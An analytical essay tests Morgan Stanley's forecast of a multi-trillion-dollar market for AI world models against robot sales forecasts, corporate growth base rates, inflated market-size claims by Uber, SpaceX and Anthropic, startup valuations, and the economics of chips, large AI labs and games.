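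For world models to earn $10 trillion a year in 2050, customers would have to spend $40 on them for every $100 they spent on robots, based on the bank's forecast of $25 trillion in total robot sales. That forecast covers only hardware, so world-model revenue could come on top of it. Wallstreetcn writes that software, maintenance and the supply chain could multiply the total.

Spending of $10 trillion a year across the 6.5 billion robots in use is about $1,540 per robot. That might be reasonable for a robotaxi that earns fares all day, but the 6.5 billion also include small drones and household robots, whose owners would be unlikely to pay that much for one software component.

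Spending of $1 trillion a year on world models is easier to imagine, because it would equal 4% of robot sales in 2050, or about $154 for each robot in use. But if robot sales grow steadily between the forecast dates, sales of all robots won't reach $1 trillion a year until about 2033. If customers also spend $1 on world models for every $10 of hardware, spending on world models will reach $1 trillion a year in about 2041. Games, films and other digital products could bring that date forward, but the robot forecast doesn't include them.

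The bank has published other figures close to $10 trillion, and none of them is a forecast of yearly sales:

| Figure | What it measures | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $12 trillion | Additional investment in Chinese industry over ten years | $1.2 trillion |
| $10 trillion to $15 trillion | Capital spending on AI over ten years | $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion |

The $12 trillion figure comes from a November 2026 podcast. More than half of the money would go into refitting existing factories, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's $12 Trillion Physical AI Bet on China's Factories* (2026). This spending is a cost to the factories' owners and would be revenue for their suppliers, only some of which sell AI. Morgan Stanley expects the investment to add about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth, but not before 2028.

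The other range, $10 trillion to $15 trillion, comes from Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley's chief executive. 金融界's *大摩：未来10年AI资本支出或达10-15万亿美元* (2026) reports that Pick expected the largest technology companies to spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on data centres and computing for 7 to 12 years. Companies had already committed or spent $2 trillion to $3 trillion of the total. Pick's range is a longer-term version of the $2.9 trillion for data-centre construction in Morgan Stanley's *AI Is Now a Macro Variable. Are You Positioned?*. Most of that computing would presumably run language models and other software, not robots.

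Pick argued that the total was not unreasonable relative to the $70 trillion value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Comparing ten years of costs with the price of all those companies' future profits suggests that investors could afford the spending, but not that they would get their money back. At the same conference, Emmanuel Roman, who runs the bond investor PIMCO, gave a separate $10 trillion figure for the AI financing he thought might build up within five years. He expected the financing to become excessive.

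### How often anything grows this fast

A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of similar cases. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend starting with one and adjusting it as evidence arrives. They calculated how fast the sales of American public companies grew over five-year periods from 1950 to 2024.

They applied the data to two forecasts from autumn 2025. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion grew by an average of 7.0% a year, and none matched OpenAI's forecast in nearly 18,900 five-year periods. Oracle expected its cloud business to grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. No company that started with at least $5.6 billion in sales had ever grown that fast.

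The robot forecast is less extreme than either of these. It requires growth of 38% a year for the first five years. In the group that started with $8 billion to $12 billion, growth averaged 5.7% a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary) of 9.6 points, so the forecast is about 3.4 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, growth that fast would occur in about one case in 3,000, but Mauboussin and Callahan point out that very fast growth is more common than a bell curve implies. In their data, about one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year.

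The robot forecast is unusual for its length, since sales have to grow by an average of 25% a year for 25 years. For comparison, Uber's revenue grew at roughly that rate for six years, from about $11 billion in 2018 to about $44 billion in 2024. To keep that up for 25 years, Uber would need revenue of about $3 trillion in 2043. Growth also tends to slow as companies get bigger. The bank allows for this by forecasting growth of 11% a year in the 2040s, but only after robot sales have reached $9 trillion.

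Base rates from companies probably make the forecast look less likely than it is, for two reasons. First, a market can grow because new companies enter it. If a market goes from one company with sales of $10 billion to twenty such companies, it grows twentyfold even though no single company has grown. Second, the sample includes supermarkets, railways and other mature businesses, while robots with modern AI are a new kind of product.

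Other differences make the forecast harder to reach. A company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, but the robot market as a whole has to attract money that people now spend on wages, cars and other things. The largest company group for which Mauboussin and Callahan give a full distribution also starts at about a tenth of the robot market's 2025 sales, and a larger total is harder to multiply.

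Actual robot sales are less encouraging. The consultancy Deloitte reports that yearly sales of industrial robots, the part of the industry with the longest record, have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021, even though enthusiasm for AI was rising fastest in those years. Deloitte thinks a turning point could come by 2030, but only if companies solve problems with data, integration and security.

AI companies have recently grown at speeds that would once have seemed implausible. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold in a year, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Mauboussin and Callahan would treat such results as a reason to raise the estimated odds of such rapid growth, as they do with OpenAI's early growth.

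But Anthropic sells software, which a new customer can use with just an account, while every additional robot needs motors, batteries and magnets. Wallstreetcn reports that the 2050 forecast requires 27 billion motors a year, 260 times as many as in 2025, and 480 times the weight of rare-earth magnets. World models are also software and could spread as quickly as chatbots, but those that control robots can't spread faster than the robots.

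### What other companies have claimed

Several companies have published market sizes as large as these. The table compares each claim with the company's revenue:

| Company | Claimed market | What it includes | Revenue | Revenue as a share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber (2019) | $5.7 trillion | Nearly all journeys in 175 countries | About $44 billion in 2024 | 0.8% |
| SpaceX (2026) | $28.5 trillion | Mostly AI for businesses | $18.7 billion in 2025 | 0.07% |
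| Anthropic (2026) | More than $30 trillion | All work that AI could do | $16.3 billion in half a year | About 0.1%, at that rate |
| Nvidia | More than $1 trillion | Industries that could use its Omniverse simulation software | About $10 billion a year from all physical AI | At most 1% |

Uber's claim is the only one old enough to judge. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) notes that Uber's $5.7 trillion figure covered even journeys by public transport. Five years later, Uber's revenue was 0.8% of that figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the figure counted everything passengers might pay, and Uber passes most of each fare on to the driver. Including food deliveries, customers spent about $163 billion through the app in 2024, or 2.9% of the claimed market. Uber became a large and profitable company anyway, but its market estimate didn't help predict that, since the estimate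 would have been the same if Uber had failed.

SpaceX's prospectus attributes $26.5 trillion of its $28.5 trillion market estimate to AI, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. Rockets and other space services account for $370 billion. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called the total "farcical". Morgan Stanley was one of the banks leading SpaceX's share sale.

The Wall Street Journal made Anthropic's figure public two months before the company filed its prospectus. Nolan explains that Anthropic counted all the work AI models could complete, instead of starting with a product category such as business software. Starting with business software would have given a much smaller figure. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who puts yearly spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5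 trillion, a twentieth of Anthropic's claim.

SpaceX's and Anthropic's figures overlap heavily because both include the same office work, and Morgan Stanley's $20 trillion to $30 trillion figure for knowledge work includes much of it too. Adding the three figures together would count many of the same wages three times. SpaceX and Anthropic also can't both win every customer in the market they share.

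Nvidia's estimate of a trillion-dollar market for Omniverse is modest by comparison. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $10 billion a year for Nvidia's revenue from robots, cars and drones, out of a total of about $303 billion. Most of that $10 billion probably comes from chips, so Omniverse's revenue is likely to be well below 1% of the market Nvidia claims for it.

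Regulators provide little protection against inflated claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can question exaggerations in a prospectus, and in 2024 it settled a case with a small biotechnology company over its claims about market potential. But Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia University, told Axios that the commission was very unlikely to do the same with SpaceX.

### The case for publishing such figures

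The usual defence of a total addressable market (TAM) is that it sets an upper limit on possible sales and isn't meant to predict them. Parekh (2026), who helped take internet companies public in the 1990s, calls it "a directional storytelling device, not a forecast" in *AI ’Beyond their Wildest Dreams’. Anthropic, Leopold & GTA 6. ARD #149*. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that professional investors treat Anthropic's $30 trillion figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own models of the company's contracts and products. They pay more attention to its reported aim of almost $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of that figure.

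An upper limit can be useful when it is low. If all the world's buyers of some component spend $500 million a year, a company that makes only that component can't grow into a $2 billion business, so an investor looking for a business that size can rule the company out. A limit of $30 trillion rules out almost nothing. Brunicki also worries that individual investors are more likely than professionals to take such a number at face value.

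Companies can also underestimate their market. Axios notes that Amazon's 1997 prospectus described a worldwide book market of $90 billion. Amazon went on to sell many other products, and its yearly revenue is now several times that amount. An investor who treated the $90 billion as a ceiling would have missed a very profitable investment. A similar example supports Jonas. In 2020 he suggested that SpaceX could be worth $175 billion, which many people thought improbable, and the company listed six years later at about ten times that value.

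This defence works for Jonas's $40 trillion, which is a rough estimate of how much work there is, but not for the $25 trillion. Wallstreetcn describes that figure as the bank's baseline scenario, with sales and units for particular years, so it is a prediction that readers can fairly compare with base rates and actual purchases. The first useful test will come in 2030, when the bank expects sales of $500 billion. No result could prove the $10 trillion figure for world models wrong, because it has no published method or date.

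## Who earns money from world models

The makers of world models could earn little even if robots and self-driving cars become a market worth trillions, though the forecast's last premise is that they will earn a lot. Investors have put billions of dollars into these companies, but there is almost no public information about what customers pay them.

### Investment and revenue

The size of a market is the amount customers spend, so money from investors doesn't count towards it. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026, and the data company PitchBook put its value after that round at about $5.4 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. That valuation takes the price the new investors paid for roughly 18.5% of the company (1 ÷ 5.4) and scales it up to the whole, so a company can reach such a valuation without selling anything to customers.

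The biggest change since the summer is AMD's purchase of World Labs. The American chipmaker agreed on 28 September to pay $8.2 billion, entirely in AMD shares, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. The price was 52% above World Labs' February valuation. AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the deal, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Morgan Stanley's clients can now own a small part of World Labs, one of the two companies in Jonas's note, by buying AMD shares.

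The other valuations are older. Shimel gives the figures for Odyssey and for Decart, an Israeli company that generates video in real time. PitchBook estimated AMI Labs' valuation after the company raised $1.03 billion in March.

| Company | Latest valuation | Public evidence of customers |
|---|---|---|
| World Labs | $8.2 billion | Marble has been available since November 2025 |
| AMI Labs | More than $4.5 billion | None; it had no product to describe in March |
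| Decart | Nearly $4 billion | A claim of more than 100,000 developers |
| Odyssey | $1.45 billion | Developers can use its model, but their number isn't public |

No revenue figure is known for any of the four. In its announcement of the sale, World Labs (2026) describes its research and its partnership with AMD but doesn't mention sales or customers. Decart's developer count comes from the company and appears in *李飞飞不等了* (2026), an article that the Chinese site 钛媒体 labels as AI-generated. Even if the count is right, it could include developers who only tried a free demonstration as well as those who pay $10,000 a month.

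Investors are also paying for researchers' expertise. Three former Google DeepMind world-model researchers, including Jack Parker-Holder of the Genie team, founded the British company Emulate in August. By mid-September they were in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). The Financial Times put the company's value before the new money at $3.7 billion, and Bloomberg put it at $3 billion. Emulate was only a few weeks old, so it can hardly have had enough customers to justify either figure. General Intuition, which trains its models on video game clips, was in talks in June to raise money at a $2 billion valuation (Riley, 2026, *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M*).

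The four companies in the table are worth about $18 billion together. That is small beside a trillion-dollar market, but it is compatible with both serious doubt and great optimism about world models. For example, if the four had a tenth of a $1 trillion market in 2041, and investors then valued them at five times their sales, they would be worth $500 billion. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay about $120 billion today if that outcome were certain, and about $18 billion if it had a 15% chance. Different assumptions would give a different percentage.

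Companies that sell robot-control software show more clearly how far valuations can exceed sales. Physical Intelligence, which makes the vision-language-action model π0.5, was in talks in October at a valuation of about $20 billion, more than the combined valuations of the four world-model companies. It had no revenue yet, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Its rival Skild AI, which investors valued at $14 billion in January, said in September that its run-rate revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $100 million. Skild's sales show that customers will pay for robot software, but a $1 trillion market would be 10,000 times that revenue, and those customers are not necessarily paying for a world model.

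### One benefit, four ways to pay for it

Suppose a world model helps a manufacturer build a more reliable warehouse robot. Customers pay $2,000 more for each one, and the manufacturer sells 10,000, which brings in an extra $20 million. How much of that counts as world-model revenue depends on where the model came from:

| Source of the world model | World-model sales | Who shares the $20 million |
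|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer licenses it for $5 million | $5 million | The seller gets $5 million and the manufacturer $15 million |
| The manufacturer builds its own | None | The manufacturer keeps it, less its engineers' pay |
| The manufacturer downloads a free model and rents $3 million of computing | None | The computing supplier gets $3 million and the manufacturer $17 million |
| A large AI lab includes it in a wider contract | No separate figure | The lab and the manufacturer |

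The numbers are invented. The world model is worth the same to the manufacturer's customers in every row, but only the first row shows a clear market for world models, and even there the seller gets a quarter of the money. Competition between robot makers could also force the manufacturer to stop charging the extra $2,000, and the warehouses would then get the benefit.

### Companies that sell world models

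To make money from a world model, a company needs one that customers can't easily build or get for free. Free alternatives are already common. Nvidia lets anyone download Cosmos 3, and Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, released HY-World 2.0 as open source in April, according to 钛媒体's *2026年，“AI新贵们”集体押注世界模型* (2026). World Labs and AMD have also promised "widely accessible open models", though they could still charge for others.

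Companies could still sell world models when free ones are available. Anyone can download a capable language model for free, yet customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars to use its models. Customers pay when the private model is clearly better or easier to run. Commercial world models may have such an advantage, since commercial video generators did much better than open ones on the What-If test. If that lead lasts and matters for robots, specialist sellers could do very well.

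But some of their sales might have little to do with robots. Goldman reports that shops use Decart's technology to show clothes moving on a customer, and that live streamers use it to change their surroundings. Decart's home page, *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On*, lists a video-editing model called Lucy, a world model called Oasis and software that makes other companies' AI run faster on Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips. A single revenue figure for Decart would combine all three. Lucy's sales would probably count towards a world-model market under Fei-Fei Li's broad definition but not under Yann LeCun's.

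Sellers may also have to share customers' spending with the companies that turn their models into products. On 13 October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who can train them further on their own data and run them on their own robots. The company explained that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". If so, a general model is only the start of a useful product, and other companies will adapt it, install and repair the robots, and deal with the customer.

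### Robot and vehicle makers

Manufacturers have good reasons to build their own world models. They already own the scarcest training data, which is recordings of what their machines did and what happened next, and many would rather not share it with a supplier that also works for their competitors.

Chinese car and robot companies are developing their own world models. 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reports that the carmaker Geely has introduced one that is meant to unify assisted driving, cabin software and chassis control. Huawei's car division rejects vision-language-action models in favour of its own "World Action" approach. Among robot makers, 智元 (AgiBot) has released GE-2, and 星海图 (Galaxea), the company behind Fast-WAM, is building tools for developing world models. The world-model specialist 极佳视界 (GigaAI) raised 3.5 billion yuan, roughly $500 million, between March and June, but it will have to find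 customers among companies that are building world models themselves.

Waymo's simulator is the clearest case of a valuable world model with no sales. It builds on Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind. If the simulator makes Waymo's cars safer, passengers may take more rides and Waymo will collect more fares. Alphabet owns both companies, so even if DeepMind charged Waymo $1 billion a year for the model, Alphabet would cancel out the payment in its consolidated accounts, and its total sales would rise only if passengers spent more.

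An independent robotaxi company might pay for a similar simulator, so Waymo's case doesn't rule out a market. But a company selling one wouldn't have Waymo, the most advanced robotaxi operator, as a customer, and might have to compete with DeepMind.

### Suppliers of chips and computing

Chip suppliers get paid before anyone knows whether world models will be profitable. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, has said each person using the Odyssey 2 model through its developer interface needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip. An H200 can cost up to $40,000, according to Goldman. At that price, a service with a million people online at once would need $40 billion of chips.

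If an H200 runs without a break for four years, it works for 35,040 hours, and its purchase price comes to about $1.14 an hour, before electricity, staff and the rest of the data centre. If it stands idle half the time because fewer people are online at night, the cost doubles to $2.28 per hour of use. Someone who used the service for 30 hours a month would need between $34 and $68 of chip time each month.

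Nvidia can afford to give away its world model, Cosmos. A robotics company that downloads it needs computing power to adapt the model and generate training videos, and much of the world's AI computing runs on Nvidia's chips. Economists call such products complements because when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. Giving Cosmos away makes sense for Nvidia if it sells enough additional chips, but a startup that has to charge for its model can't match the price.

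AMD seems to have bought World Labs for a similar reason. According to Dina (2026), in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*, AMD expects the team to show it how the demands on its chips are changing, and wants to use this to plan future products. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports that the researchers will keep developing models while working with AMD's engineers. Designing a chip takes years, so early knowledge of what models will require could be worth a great deal to AMD even if Marble never makes a profit. The $8.2 billion is therefore weak evidence of future world-model sales.

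Before the buyout, AMD had already invested in World Labs, which used its Instinct chips, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money can come back as payment for computing. AMD then reports a sale, although no outside customer has yet bought a world model. Nvidia, AMD's main rival, had also invested in World Labs, so it was presumably among the shareholders AMD bought out.

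Chip companies would profit from a boom in world models, but they would profit almost as much if the same chips ran language models. This makes them a safer investment in AI in general, but their sales are a poor test of the forecast because sales could rise for years without any growth in demand for world models.

### The large AI labs

The large labs can add a world model to products that people already pay for. Google includes Genie 4 in its AI Ultra subscription, along with its language models. People may subscribe for Genie, for Gemini or for both, so it is hard to infer Genie's value from the subscription price. Google can run Genie at a loss if it keeps subscribers from leaving, which makes it harder for a startup whose only product is a world model to compete.

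The labs also own the language models that some world models rely on. Genie 4 uses Gemini to plan events. A company without a strong language model would have to buy one, perhaps from a competitor. OpenAI, which Dina lists among Physical Intelligence's rivals, is hiring for robotics.

The labs' position isn't secure. Three people left Google DeepMind to start Emulate, and within weeks investors were discussing a valuation in the billions. If a few researchers can take with them the knowledge needed to build a leading world model, neither the labs nor the startups have much protection from new competitors. Those researchers would receive a large part of the gains as pay and shares, and customers would benefit from lower prices.

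### Games as a test

Games are a good test because many of the likely customers already exist, and a model's mistakes in a game don't physically hurt anyone. In Matt Cost's two long-run scenarios, existing game companies might adopt world models as tools, or a new kind of game might displace those companies. The two scenarios lead to very different amounts of revenue.

Suppose an online fantasy game takes in $100 million a year, and its studio spends $20 million a year on scenery and levels. A world model might save a quarter of that spending, or $5 million. A seller that charged half the saving would earn $2.5 million a year, 2.5% of what the players pay.

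In the other scenario, the seller of the world model runs the whole game and collects the $100 million. But every hour of play needs a chip in a data centre, whereas a conventional game runs mostly on a computer or console that the player has already bought. At Odyssey 2's rate, the chips would cost $57 million a year if they were always busy and $114 million if they were idle half the time. The seller could therefore replace the studio and still lose money, with most of the revenue going to the chip supplier. This result depends on the cost of computing, which will probably fall, according to Cost. If one chip could serve ten players, the bill would be between $5.7 million and $11.4 million, and the seller would have most of the $100 million left after paying it.

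The obstacles that *Cost* treats as more serious would remain, including delay. A conventional game at 60 frames a second can respond within about 17 milliseconds, plus whatever the screen and controller add. Nvidia's interactive version of Cosmos works in chunks of at least a sixth of a second, about ten times as long. The player also has to wait for the signal to travel to the data centre and back. Few people would mind the delay in a game about exploring a castle, but they would in a sword fight.

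Memory is harder. Suppose a player hides a sword in a barrel and comes back a week later. An ordinary game stores the sword's location as one line in a database. A world model, even if it could run that long, would have to find the right moment in a week of play and draw the same sword in the same barrel. If another player had taken the sword, it would have to draw the barrel without it.

Players also expect the same move to have the same result. If a jump across a ditch works as designed 99.9% of the time, a player who makes 1,000 jumps has a 63% chance of at least one unfair fall. Developers can make a model reproduce a result exactly by reusing its random numbers, but only if everything else is identical. Two players rarely approach a ditch from exactly the same spot.

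Updates may be the most awkward obstacle for a studio. If players complain that a sword is too powerful in a conventional game, a programmer can change one number to reduce its damage from 10 to 9. A world model has no such number, so its developers would have to retrain it or give it an instruction, then check that bows, shields and dragons still behaved as before.

Conventional software could handle the sword, the barrel and the damage while a world model generates the pictures, much as Cosmos Transfer follows a physics engine. This would solve much of the problem with memory and updates. It also favours the adoption scenario, since today's companies already own the software that keeps track of these things. Tencent has begun to do something similar. According to 钛媒体, it used its large store of game data to build a model that cuts the time to create an open-world map from months to ten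 to twenty minutes. Tencent can keep the savings because it both developed the model and owns games.

Displacement is more plausible in new kinds of entertainment that don't need exact rules, such as a dreamlike world that a player explores for ten minutes. These might attract people who don't play games now, whose spending would be new revenue. Nobody has yet shown that these people would pay regularly.

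### Jonas's forecast for 2027

On Morgan Stanley's podcast around 1 December 2026, Jonas said he expected deployments of autonomous cars, trucks and sidewalk delivery robots in the United States and China to rise five- to tenfold in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St. He thought humanoids were a long way from useful work at scale because their price and productivity weren't yet far better than a human worker's. He saw a nearer opportunity for American manufacturers in robot arms and machines that move goods, especially in new chip factories.

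Jonas divides the field into "AI 1.0", software that turns energy into intelligence, and "AI 2.0", machines that move and handle things. The United States led in AI 1.0 because it had better computing and models, but he thinks China may lead in AI 2.0 because it is closer to the suppliers, the factories and the data they produce. That would be a problem for American companies that sell world models, because China's carmakers and robot companies are building their own.

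Checking the forecast requires a starting point, and 24/7 Wall St. doesn't give one. The best recent count for a single company is Waymo's. Its recall in November covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, so growth in line with the forecast would give it:

| | Vehicles at the end of 2027 | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold rise | 22,440 | 14% |
| Tenfold rise | 44,880 | 21% |

Waymo could miss both figures without proving Jonas wrong, because the forecast covers every operator in two countries. California's ban on Waymo cars using freeways could slow the company down while Chinese companies grow faster. No single public source gives the total for both countries, including trucks and sidewalk robots, so anyone checking the forecast will need to add up the operators' own counts today and again in a year.

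The word "deployments" is also ambiguous, since it could mean all the machines in service or only those that companies add during the year. Revenue also depends on the mix of machines. If the two countries had 10,000 self-driving vehicles and 10,000 sidewalk robots, and only the robots increased, to 90,000, the total would rise fivefold, from 20,000 to 100,000. But a small robot that delivers lunches earns far less than a robotaxi, so revenue would rise much more slowly than the count.

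World models don't appear in 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the episode. A tenfold rise in self-driving cars would support Jonas's long-standing confidence in robots, but it wouldn't show who had earned money from world models, because the operators might have used their own, free ones or none.
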